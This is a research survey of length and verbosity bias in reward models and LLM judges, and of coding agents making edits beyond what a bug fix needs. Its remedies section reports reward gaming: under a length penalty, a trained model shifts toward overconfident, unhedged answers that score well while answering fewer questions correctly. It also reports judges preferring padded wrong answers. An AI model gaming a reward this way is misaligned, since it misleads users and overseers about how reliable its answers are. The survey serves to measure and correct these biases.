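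Suppose a manager compares two meeting summaries. Summary A gives all five decisions and also mentions Priya's forty complaints. Summary B gives four of the decisions and nothing else. The manager picks A because of the fifth decision, but would have preferred it without the complaints. The training data records only that A won, as it would if the manager had found the complaints useful or hadn't noticed them. Training then raises the score of the whole summary, including the complaints.

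A single choice doesn't reveal a false sentence either. If answer A had stated the wrong advertising budget and the manager had picked it anyway, the record would be the same. Over many pairs, though, annotators tend to reject answers in which they notice errors, and the reward model can learn from that. The signal about padding is weaker because people who notice unneeded words often don't mind them.

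### How length comes to stand in for quality

In open collections of preference pairs, the longer answer is chosen 56% to 63% of the time, according to Wang and colleagues. A longer answer often contains more of what the person asked for, so this doesn't necessarily mean that annotators like padding.

Suppose people compare 100 pairs of summaries. In 60 pairs they pick the longer summary because it includes more decisions, and in 40 they pick the shorter one because the longer one is padded. A reward model that could count decisions would not need to use length. A model that can measure only length fits these choices best by scoring the longer summary b points higher, where σ(b) = 0.6, so b = log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Repeating the launch date in a summary would then raise its score by 0.41 without adding a decision.

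The imbalance grows when developers use the scores to select answers. When the longer summary scores 0.41 higher, the crude model predicts that people would choose it 60% of the time, but a program that always picks the highest-scoring summary will pick it every time. Real reward models respond to much more than length, but Wang and colleagues note that training turns the mild imbalance in the data into a strong correlation between length and score.

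### The repetitive list

The best-known test of length bias in language-model judges comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Zheng, Chiang and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original, so that a list of five items became a list of ten. A judge failed if it rated the padded answer above the original answer.

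| Judge | Failures out of 23 | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude-v1 | 21 | 91.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 21 | 91.3% |
| GPT-4 | 2 | 8.7% |

All three judges correctly called a tie when the two answers were identical, so the failures weren't random. But a judge also passed if it called the padded and original answers equally good, so GPT-4's 21 passes don't show that it recognised the repetition as a fault.

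One result in the same study goes against the idea that padding is harder to detect than false content. When GPT-4 graded pairs of answers to ten maths questions, with each pair shown in both orders, it accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. Asking it to reason step by step reduced this to 6, and giving it a reference solution reduced it to 3. With ordinary instructions, GPT-4 was therefore fooled by wrong maths far more often than by repeated lists. The two tests aren't matched, but the difference makes sense because a judge can see repetition from the answer alone but has to solve the problem to check the maths.

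Repeated lists are also an unusually blatant kind of padding. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, looked at ordinary differences in length. They generated 100 answers to each of three creative-writing prompts and had GPT-4 compare pairs of them. It tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. They note that the longer answers may have been better.

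Saito and colleagues therefore compared GPT-4 with people, using conversations that human annotators had already judged. The people also tended to prefer longer answers. GPT-4 usually agreed with them when they had picked the longer answer, but agreement was low when they had picked the shorter one, because GPT-4 often still chose the longer one. The researchers' measure of verbosity bias, which is based on this gap in agreement, was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 thus favoured length more than people did, even though it had resisted the repeated list.

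### Judges from 2025 and 2026

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five later models on 50 pairs, each made of a short answer and an expanded version that was supposed to elaborate without adding facts. The padding score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one, so a judge that always calls a tie scores 0.

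Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length and checked whether the judges preferred the complete version.

| Judge | Padding score | Padding score with step-by-step reasoning | Preferred the complete answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% |
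| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% |

A judge that always picked the longer answer would get 100% in the last column, so those figures are weak evidence that Llama and the two Gemini models recognized completeness. They are stronger evidence for GPT-4o and Claude, which preferred longer answers when the extra length made them more complete but not when it was filler.

I would not read much into Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers. With 50 pairs, a score of −0.12 means that it chose the shorter answer in six more pairs than the longer one. In 16 of the pairs, the "expanded" answer was also shorter than the original. Soumik scored the judges by actual length, so in those pairs a judge that chose the original over the attempted padding was counted as preferring the longer answer.

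Asking the judges to reason first moved GPT-4o from roughly neutral to a clear preference for longer answers and removed Claude's preference for shorter ones. Soumik found no way of instructing or combining the judges that reduced length bias in all of them.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, got the opposite result with a small model, Qwen 3 4B. They used pairs in which one answer was verifiably better and had another model lengthen the worse one. The judge's verdicts were 83% consistent when it reasoned first and 74% when it didn't. A likely explanation is that reasoning can uncover a fault in the worse answer. Soumik's pairs had no such fault, so reasoning may have led the judge to prefer an answer for its extra detail.

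Evidence on newer judges is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no length bias in the 21 judges it audited, which include Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The highest figure was 0.010, for the older GPT-4o-mini. But the paper used one set of instructions and a different measure from Soumik's, and it warns against assuming that the bias has gone away in other tasks. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that read both images and text and found that wordiness swayed them more than the order of the answers did. Some strongly favoured a wordier answer with the same meaning. Length bias therefore seems to depend a good deal on the model, the task and the instructions.

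### Comparing models with people on the same pairs

A model's preference for longer answers is a mistake only if the people who use them prefer shorter ones. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by showing people and models the same pairs of answers. The answers in each pair were meant to differ in only one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness.

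To make a length pair, GPT-4o was asked to lengthen an answer without changing anything else, then to shorten the result. The pair consists of these two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should affect both. For each feature, such as length, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The models tested were four reward models, all trained on the same preference dataset, and three language-model judges.

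The reward models scored the longer answer higher in 60.1% of pairs, while the majority of people preferred it in 33.7%. The models scored the answer with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, while the majority of people preferred it in 20.9%. Across all five features, the models' scores disagreed with the human majority's preference in 39.4% of pairs. Lists were an exception, since people preferred answers with lists and the models also scored them higher.

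Reward models also chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time. Vague answers touch on many aspects of a subject without giving specifics, so much of their text may be superfluous. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that annotators penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove false. If so, a writer can avoid being caught in an error by adding padding, and the reward model learns to score padded answers higher.

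One reason to be careful with the figures for length is that lengthening an answer sometimes changed its content. In the paper's example, "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health" becomes a sentence that also recommends at least 30 minutes of exercise a day and names jogging and cycling. Some readers would want those details, so a model that scores the longer version higher isn't necessarily rewarding filler.

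People also disagreed about length more than about any other feature. Calculated from the published agreement rate, all three raters agreed on only 14 of the 89 length pairs that had a majority, compared with 29 of 91 for jargon and 40 of 95 for lists. Three raters choosing at random between two answers would all agree a quarter of the time, although these raters could also answer "tie", which makes full agreement less likely. Overall, the raters fairly clearly preferred shorter answers, by about two to one, but the majority verdict on any single pair is weak evidence that the longer answer was worse.

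### Padded and correct, or concise and wrong

Later reward models can have the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) collected three answers to each of a set of school maths problems: a concise correct one (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184) and a padded correct one (477). They measured how often five reward models scored the concise answer above the incorrect one, and how often they scored the padded answer above it. Without length bias, the two rates would be the same.

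All five models performed significantly differently depending on whether the correct answer was concise or padded. The oldest, based on the DeBERTa model, did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but usually picked it when it was padded. Several newer models did worse when it was padded, sometimes preferring a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues think developers overcorrected when they selected training data to remove the preference for length.

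For these newer models, padding could lower an answer's score more than being wrong did. This is evidence against the claim that judges always penalise superfluous content less than false content. It doesn't show that the models can identify unnecessary sentences, since a penalty on length alone would produce the same result. Length bias also varies with the task. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, still tended to score longer answers higher across a broad benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.27.

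RM-Bench also tests whether reward models choose a correct answer over a longer wrong one. It starts with pairs of detailed, formatted answers, one right and one wrong, and has a language model rewrite each as detailed plain text and as a short answer. It then compares each style of right answer with each style of wrong answer. The table shows how often a reward model trained by Wang and colleagues picked the right answer, before and after they tried to remove its bias.

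| Pair | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer is longer or more formatted | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Both answers have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Wrong answer is longer or more formatted | 42.4% | 56.6% |

Before the correction, a wrong answer with a stylistic advantage beat the right one more often than not. The extra text in the detailed answers may not be padding, but the result shows that length and formatting can hide false content as well as superfluous content.

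To correct the bias, they estimated how each training pair affected the model's performance on the three groups, then reweighted the pairs and retrained the model. The model gained 14.2 points where style pointed to the wrong answer, lost 14.0 where it pointed to the right one, and became slightly worse where the styles matched. So the model relied less on style but didn't get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

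### Remedies and their side effects

The simplest remedy is to subtract something from the score for every word. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, used the formula

new score = r − λ × (number of tokens / 100),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 4, a sentence of 20 tokens costs 0.8 points whether it announces the launch date or repeats it. The penalty removes padding only if the original reward model already values the repeat at less than 0.8 points and the announcement at more. If the reward model undervalues something the reader needs, the penalty will remove that too.

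Bharadwaj and colleagues instead retrained the reward models, adding 1,000 existing preference pairs in which they had lengthened the answer that people rejected. Afterwards the models chose the longer answer about 15 percentage points less often, which brought them closer to people's overall rate. But the share of pairs on which they disagreed with the human majority fell by only 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0, so there is no clear evidence that the models learned which longer answers to reject. Noisy human verdicts may partly explain this, as may the training pairs, in which the lengthened answer was always the one that people had already rejected.

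Fein and colleagues edited the reward model's internal activity. They averaged the activity produced by padded correct answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and treated the difference as a direction that represents length. If p is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the activity for a new answer, the corrected activity is

h − (p · h)p.

Correcting the models narrowed the gap between concise and padded answers in the maths test. When the corrected models chose the best of 64 solutions to new problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Accuracy on a broad benchmark fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method appears to do little harm, but it only slightly improves how often the models choose correct answers.

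A correction can appear to work on existing answers but fail when developers use the reward model to train another model. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, with different weights λ on the length penalty. As they raised λ from 0 (no penalty) to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, but the share of open trivia questions the model answered correctly fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84.

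Training without the penalty caused neither change, so the penalty was responsible. The researchers call this reward bias substitution. When a model can no longer raise its score through length, training pushes it towards something else that the reward model scores highly, in this case sounding confident. They expect length penalties to discourage hedging, and Fein and colleagues' results suggest why dropping hedges would raise the score. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer made reward models much less likely to rank it above an incorrect one. Readers can use a hedge to judge how far to trust an answer, even though it may look like padding. Losing hedges would explain the higher confidence, but not why fewer answers were correct.

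Such side effects are easy to miss. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overshoots. Their proof gives four cases in which the same corrected reward model gets the same test results, but training with it ranges from successful to harmful depending on the language model being trained. Developers therefore have to check the confidence and flattery of a model's answers after training, as well as their length.

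Fein and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another. Five of them, including Fein and colleagues' own method, lowered answer quality in at least one setting. Another correction cut the correlation between length and score across a whole set of answers from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter ones, so a correction that works on average can still be wrong for individual questions.

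### Three kinds of added text

A length penalty treats all added text alike. He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain*, tested a score that is meant to reward only new and relevant text. It is neither a reward model nor a language-model judge. It turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates how much the sentence adds:

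gain = ½ log(1 + α zᵀΣz).

Here z is the sentence's vector, α increases as the sentence gets closer to the question, and Σ represents what the answer has not yet covered. An irrelevant sentence gains little because α is small. A repeated sentence gains less than it did the first time because Σ has shrunk in the direction of z.

They took 100 answers and added text twice as long as the original. With one of the small models they used to produce the vectors, the average score changed as follows:

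| Added text | Change in score |
| --- | --- |
| Irrelevant, from answers to other questions | 0.5% |
| Redundant, repeated from the same answer | 2.5% |
| New and relevant, from other answers to the same question | 105% |

An automatic score can therefore ignore some kinds of padding without ignoring length altogether. The test was easy, though, because the researchers chose irrelevant text whose vectors were far from the question's, and the score uses much the same property to discount text. Priya's forty complaints would be a harder test, because they come from the same meeting and concern the page whose launch the team decided on. Adding a sentence also can't lower the score, so the score can ignore padding but can't penalise it.

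He and colleagues separately tested false content by replacing the correct answer to a factual question with a wrong one, such as the wrong capital for Germany. With the default settings and a small model, the correct version scored higher only about 66% of the time. Adjusting the settings raised this to as much as 93%, and a larger model was nearly perfect under many settings. The simplest version of the method handled crude padding better than it handled false facts.

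### Padding without a matched false sentence

A matched test would compare each padded answer with a copy of the original answer that has a false sentence as long as the padding. The repetitive-list test, Soumik's expanded answers and the length pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* don't include copies with false sentences.

A preference for padded answers shows that a judge tolerates padding. Showing that it tolerates padding more than errors requires a comparison with copies of the same answers that have a false sentence added instead. A false sentence also makes an answer longer, so a judge with a strong length bias might reward both copies. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-4 systematically preferred long answers even when they were wrong.

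Fein and colleagues' maths answers come closest to a matched test, because wrong and padded answers can both be compared with the same concise, correct answer. One could measure how much a reward model's score drops for each fault. But the padded answers are nearly three times as long as the concise ones, while the wrong answers are about the same length, so the two faults differ greatly in size.

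Even a matched test couldn't show whether a judge failed to detect the padding or detected it but didn't penalize it, unless the judge also had to mark every sentence that could be cut.

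## Removal tests on code written by AI

Code allows cleaner tests of superfluous content than chat answers do, because an experimenter can plant a bug in a working program and know how small the repair could be. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, did this with 400 short Python functions. They made one or two small changes to each, such as replacing < with ≤ or shifting an index by one, and kept the function only if it then failed its tests. Undoing these changes fully repairs the function, which means changing a single token in half of the functions and never more than two lines.

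### A one-line bug and a sixty-line repair

Zhu and colleagues measure how far a repair goes beyond the smallest one. Let C be the function with the bug, G the smallest repair and M the model's repair. The distance d between two versions is the fewest tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. Then

excess distance = d(M, C) − d(G, C).

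Suppose the buggy function has 100 tokens and the smallest repair replaces one of them, so d(G, C) is 1/100. If a model makes the same replacement but also adds 25 tokens, its function has 125 tokens and d(M, C) is 26/125, or 0.208. The excess distance is 0.208 − 0.01 = 0.198, which is close to the average of 0.195 for working repairs when the researchers simply asked models to fix the function.

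Some repairs were much larger. One function had an off-by-one boundary error that a programmer could fix by changing one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, which checked the input, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. Both repairs pass the same five tests. The researchers gave this function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models whose repairs passed every time, each model's median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

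Five passed tests would be weak evidence that the 60 lines are superfluous, since the tests may never use a missing value as input. The original function is better evidence, because the benchmark accepted it as a correct solution without those lines. A judge can therefore point to a working version instead of showing that nothing depends on the extra code.

A large excess distance doesn't always mean padding, because a model may fix the bug in a different but reasonable way. An annotator checked 100 working repairs with high excess distances and found unnecessary edits in 79. Another 17 were valid alternative fixes, and 4 were unclear.

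### How well people and models agreed

Three developers with five to ten years of experience compared 100 pairs of working repairs, without knowing which model had written them. All three agreed on which repair was more faithful to the original code in 89 pairs, and on which was easier to review in 77. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several judges, was 0.85 for faithfulness and 0.69 for ease of review. Ranking the repairs by excess distance gave the same result as the majority in 97% of the pairs with a clear majority on faithfulness.

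This agreement is very high by the standards of the summary studies, but the developers had an easier question. They could say which repair was more faithful just by comparing how much of the original function each one kept, without deciding whether any particular line was necessary. They agreed somewhat less on ease of review, which depends more on the reader.

Zhu and colleagues also showed GPT-5.5 the smallest repair alongside each of 530 large repairs and had it sort the extra changes into types. About 64% of the large repairs added broad checks or fallbacks, 35% changed what the function returns or does to other data ("contract drift"), and 24% added features such as extra plotting.

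When five models labelled 500 repairs independently, they agreed most on added features (kappa of 0.90) and least on contract drift (0.40). Contract drift is the type closest to false content because it changes how the function behaves, so this result suggests that judges don't always agree less about superfluous content than about false content. A judge can recognise a new plot by reading the code, but may have to work out what the code does on unusual input to recognise a change in behaviour.

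### Asking the model to preserve the code

The simplest remedy that Zhu and colleagues tried was to end the request with "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Across 50 model settings, average excess distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of functions repaired rose from 81.5% to 83.7%. That share rose in 40 of the 50 settings. GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting nearly halved its excess distance, from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7, whose excess distance was already low, barely changed.

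The extra clause works as a frame condition, since it tells the model what should stay the same. Stricter versions reduced the excess further when the researchers tried them on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B:

| Instruction | Excess distance | Functions repaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fix the function | 0.123 | 79.0% |
| Keep as much of the original as possible | 0.074 | 80.3% |
| Find the bug first, then fix it | 0.050 | 81.3% |
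| Make the smallest possible patch | 0.035 | 80.8% |
| Stay within a budget of three edited lines | 0.024 | 79.3% |

Limiting each repair to three changed lines cut the excess by 80% without lowering the pass rate, but every bug in this benchmark needs at most two changed lines. The same limit would rule out the correct repair for a bug that needs ten.

These results measure how models write code, which is only indirect evidence of how well they judge what is unnecessary. A model that makes smaller repairs when asked may have detected that further changes were unnecessary, or it may just be copying more of the original code.

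Researchers who know the smallest repair can also train a model to avoid unnecessary changes. Zhu and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a reward of 0.1 minus the excess distance for each working repair, and −0.2 for each failed one. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scored worse than a failure. On types of bug not seen in training, the model's average excess distance was 0.050 and it repaired 78% of the functions. When the reward was based only on the tests, its average excess distance was 0.189 and it repaired 74%. Unlike the length penalties for chat answers, this penalty applies only to changes beyond what the repair needs, so it doesn't push the model to leave out something necessary.

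### Other benchmarks with small edits

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also plants bugs in working programs, but it scores repairs by the lines changed. Precision is roughly the share of changed lines that the repair needed, with a small allowance for longer fixes, and recall is the share of bugs fixed. On 5,751 programs, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had instructions to make minimal changes. Each passed the tests about 76% of the time, but precision was 40% for GPT-5.1-Codex and 72% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models showed a similar gap on longer bugs. GPT-5.5 passed 84% of the time with 61% precision, while Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 85% of the time with 78% precision.

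On the same benchmark, models that could retry, with or without seeing the test results, fixed more bugs, but their precision stayed about the same or fell. This would be expected if tests can reveal that code is still broken but not that the model has changed too much of it.

*Can It Edit?* (Cassano, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a measure called ExcessCode, the share of changed lines that the tests never run. It is easier to compute because it doesn't require knowing the smallest repair or repeatedly removing code. But it misses unnecessary lines that the tests do run. In the date-reading function from the earlier example, the unneeded check on the input's type runs every time, so ExcessCode would not count it.

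### Undoing one block at a time

Real coding tasks rarely come with a known smallest solution. Goel and colleagues therefore applied the removal test to 7,660 patches by 18 models, all of which had already passed their tasks' tests. Of these, 6,728 came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real coding tasks in Python, and 932 came from DeepSWE, which has 113 longer tasks in five languages. The method has five steps:

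1. Replay the agent's edits in order, recording which step wrote each line.
2. Split the finished patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. A new file counts as one block.
3. Separate the blocks of code from tests, documentation, settings and comments.
4. Undo each block on its own and rerun the task's tests, which serve as the oracle.
5. Do the same with the patch that human developers wrote for the task.

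A patch's necessity precision is the share of its blocks that turn out to be needed. For example, a patch with one needed block out of four has a necessity precision of 25%.

The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did on SWE-bench Verified. In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) found a similar excess in 28 earlier systems, whose median successful patch had 122% more changed lines than the developers' patch. Goel and colleagues found that 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation. Counting only code, the median model changed 0.86 times as many lines as the developers, so the larger totals don't show that agents write more than twice as much as they need to.

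Many of those extra tests are useful even if nobody asked for them. When the researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code, the agents' tests caught 68% of them and caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's own tests missed.

For code alone, 11% of the blocks in the average agent patch on SWE-bench Verified were unneeded, compared with 14% for the developers' patches. Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than the developers, four showed no clear difference, and three versions of Gemini Flash left more. On DeepSWE, the averages were 20% for agents and 21% for developers.

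The 11% figure makes agents' code look leaner than it is. More than half of the agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified contain only one block of code, which automatically counts as needed because undoing it brings back the original problem. In patches with several blocks, about 25% of the agents' blocks were unneeded by this test, roughly the same as the 27% for developers.

Pass rates don't show which models leave more unneeded code. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded blocks per task and Gemini 1.23. On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

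Agents wrote 83% of the 3,987 unneeded blocks as part of the fix itself, so a reviewer can't pick them out by their appearance. They wrote only 154 while exploring or debugging. Unneeded code would be easier to find if it were mostly forgotten debugging lines, which a simple program can search for.

### The effect of the oracle

The task's tests marked about a third of the developers' own blocks as unneeded, but further checks, called probes, showed that most of these blocks affect the program's behaviour. Goel and colleagues also ran probes on the agents' blocks that the tests had marked as unneeded, comparing the full patch, the patch without the block and the developers' version.

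Of the 3,559 agent blocks that they probed, 89% changed the program's behaviour. The comparison with the developers' version divides the blocks as follows:

| Result of the probes | Share of blocks |
| --- | --- |
| The developers' version behaves like the patch without the block | 45% |
| The developers' version behaves like the full patch | 35% |
| Mixed results, or the developers' version matches neither | 8% |
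| Removing the block makes no difference | 11% |

Suppose the type check in the date-reading function returns an empty result when the input is a number. If the developers' version raises an error instead, the check belongs in the first row. If the developers' version also returns an empty result, the check belongs in the second row, and the tests probably missed behavior the developers wanted.

The stronger oracle counts a block as needed if removing it makes a test fail or takes away behaviour that the developers' version has. Counting all blocks together, the share of developers' code marked as unneeded falls from 33% under the tests alone to about 5% under this oracle. As an average over patches, it falls from 14% to 3%. The paper compares the 33% with the 3%, but these figures aren't directly comparable because they are calculated in different ways.

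The choice of oracle even decides whether agents or developers look more wasteful. These figures are averages over patches on SWE-bench Verified:

| A block counts as needed if removing it... | Unneeded, agents | Unneeded, developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| makes a task test fail | 11.3% | 13.6% |
| makes a test fail or removes behaviour the developers' version has | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| makes a test fail or changes behaviour in any way | 2.2% | 3.0% |

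The middle row favours the developers because it uses their own patches as the reference. Any developer block that affects a probe counts as needed, while an agent's block also has to match what the developers did. If an agent's block handles an unusual input sensibly but differently from the developers, it doesn't count as needed. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, warn about the same problem in tests for errors. Two correct patches can handle unspecified inputs differently, so a difference from the reference justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that the patch is wrong.

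The last row has the opposite fault. It would count an unwanted feature as needed simply because the feature does something.

None of the three checks involves a person judging whether the block should stay. Goel and colleagues planned to have people label 80 blocks but have not yet done so. Two language models labelled the same blocks and agreed on 72, with a kappa of 0.63.

### Models auditing their own patches

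The researchers also tested whether models could find the unneeded code themselves. They showed each SWE-bench Verified patch to the model that had written it, or to a closely related one, and asked it to justify every change and drop any it couldn't. The audit covered 6,345 patches with 13,729 blocks of code.

The models dropped 1,238 blocks, of which 813 were unneeded under the stronger oracle, for a precision of 65.7%. Choosing blocks at random would have given a precision of about 17%, the share of all blocks that were unneeded, so the models could clearly recognise some superfluous code. But the patches contained 2,291 unneeded blocks, and the models left nearly two-thirds of them in place, for a recall of 35.5%.

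Changing the oracle has a large effect on precision and a much smaller one on recall:

| Oracle used to grade the audit | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task tests alone | 78.5% | 28.8% |
| Tests plus comparison with the developers' version | 65.7% | 35.5% |
| Tests plus any change in behaviour | 16.4% | 28.7% |

The deletions are the same in every row, but the models would seem careful if judged by the first oracle and reckless if judged by the last. Recall stays between 29% and 36%, so the models miss most unneeded code whichever of these definitions is right.

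The audit's result may depend on the question, since a model can nearly always produce a reason to keep a safety check, and asking for a justification may lead it to keep too much. The models also dropped fewer than 4% of the needed blocks, which suggests they were cautious, so the audit doesn't measure how much unneeded code they could have found if they had been less cautious.

### Pruning with tests

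Goel and colleagues also tried removing code automatically, using only tests that an agent could run while working. A program undid one block at a time and left it out if the tests still passed, then tried the next block on the shortened patch. If two blocks do the same job, this keeps the program from deleting both.

They could apply this to only 2,495 patches, because the others had no suitable test command or failed an initial check. The table compares pruning with the self-audit:

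| Method | Precision | Recall | Patches that still pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-audit | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with the agent's tests | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with the agent's tests and the project's existing tests | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |
| Deleting only what both the audit and the fuller set of tests reject | 67.7% | 27.1% | 98.3% |

Pruning with both sets of tests found nearly twice as large a share of the unneeded code as the self-audit, but more than half of the blocks it deleted were needed. It broke about 11% of the patches. That figure understates the risk, because the program never deleted a patch's last remaining block and so couldn't alter the 1,468 patches that had only one. It broke roughly a quarter of the 1,027 patches it could alter.

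Most of the wrong deletions removed code that handled situations neither set of tests covered, as one would expect from incomplete tests. Better tests would help, but an agent fixing a new problem has neither the benchmark's hidden tests nor the developers' finished version.

Luo and colleagues had similar trouble when they asked Claude 4.5 Sonnet to shorten patches from four coding systems. Claude made the patches much smaller, but each system then solved 29 to 44 fewer tasks than the 254 to 359 it had solved originally. They also found that systems instructed to make minimal changes wrote patches about as large as those from systems without that instruction. This may not contradict the result on short functions, because Luo and colleagues compared different systems, not the same system with and without the instruction. Developers may also have been more likely to add the instruction to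 systems that wrote too much.

A model trained to shorten patches did better. Luo and colleagues trained it on pairs of longer and shorter versions, many of which they made by having GPT-5.2 inflate a concise developer patch. The model reduced the average excess in changed lines over developers' patches from 242% to 4%, and the systems solved about as many tasks as before or more. The total number of solved tasks can hide patches that the model broke, because it also repaired some faulty ones while shortening them. When the researchers kept a shortened patch only if it passed the tests, each of the four systems solved 23 to 42 more tasks than before.

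### Bugs and unneeded code in the same patches

None of these studies had the same judge look for both bugs and unneeded code in the same patches. The self-audit's recall for unneeded code was 35.5%, but we can't tell whether the models would have found a larger share of planted bugs. The audited patches had all passed their tests, so the obvious errors were already gone.

The closest comparison comes from the bugs that Goel and colleagues planted to measure the value of the agents' tests. The benchmark's tests caught 83% of the bugs in needed code but only 31% of those in unneeded code. The agents' own tests caught 73% and 31%, respectively.

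Part of this gap follows from the definition of an unneeded block, because tests whose results don't change when a whole block is removed will often miss a small mistake inside it. The gap still matters in practice, because most of the unneeded blocks change what the program does. When an agent adds code the task doesn't need, the tests are less likely to catch a mistake in it.

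## What reviewers notice in real code changes

On most shared projects, a programmer submits new code for review as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that the project's maintainers can discuss, send back, reject or merge. A reviewer sees the added and deleted lines with a little surrounding code, the programmer's description, and usually the results of automated tests. The reviewer can also look at the rest of the codebase, but has to choose to open it.

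Suppose an agent needs to turn text into a date and writes a new function, although the project already has one in another folder. A reviewer who remembers the old function can point to it. The changed lines don't show that it exists, so any other reviewer would have to search the project without knowing whether there is anything to find.

### Duplicated functions and polite comments

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for such duplicates in 617 pull requests to one Python project, crewAI. They used a model to turn each function into a vector, so that functions with similar jobs get similar vectors even if the code looks different. For a pull request P with new functions f, in a project with existing functions g,

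redundancy(P) = the highest value of cos(v(f), v(g)) over all pairs of f and g,

where v(f) is the vector for f, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. If a pull request adds two functions whose closest matches in the old code score 0.35 and 0.80, its redundancy is 0.80. The researchers used a tool to exclude functions that the author had only moved or renamed.

AI-written pull requests had an average similarity score of 0.287, compared with 0.153 for human ones. The score depends only on the closest match, so adding another function can raise it but never lower it, and the comparison doesn't adjust for how many functions each pull request added. The higher average therefore doesn't mean that agents duplicated twice as much code. Two similar functions may also both be necessary, for instance if they request data from different services. The result suggests that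 agents reused less of this project's code than people did, but it doesn't show how many of their functions could have been deleted.

Huang and colleagues used a program to classify the emotions in reviewers' comments. Comments on AI-written pull requests were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while comments on human-written ones showed more anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The researchers suggest that reviewers relax because AI-written code looks plausible, so they check that it works but don't check it for repetition.

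They may be right, but emotions in comments are poor evidence of what reviewers noticed. A reviewer who has found a duplicate can say so neutrally, as in "We already have a function for this, please use it." Reviewers may also be less likely to get angry with a program than with a colleague. The comments came from 3,858 pull requests across many projects, only 617 of which had redundancy scores, so the study doesn't show how reviewers reacted to the most redundant ones. Counting the comments that mention duplication would have been a better test.

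A lack of comments is also hard to interpret, because some reviewers may have seen unneeded code and let it through. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites research in which 64.7% of pull requests received no comments. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study in which the median pull request had no comments on specific lines, whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

### Reasons for rejecting AI-written code

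Reviewers sometimes object to excess. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 567 pull requests that developers made with the coding agent Claude Code. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of a matched set of pull requests written by humans. The researchers read the discussion of all 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests to find out why they were rejected. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) did the same for 306 rejected bug fixes by four agents.

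| | Watanabe and colleagues | Abujadallah and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected pull requests | 92 | 306 |
| Wrong, incomplete or breaks something | 1 | 20 |
| Failed automated checks | – | 21 |
| Possibly excess | 6 | 0 |
| No clear reason | 60 | 151 |

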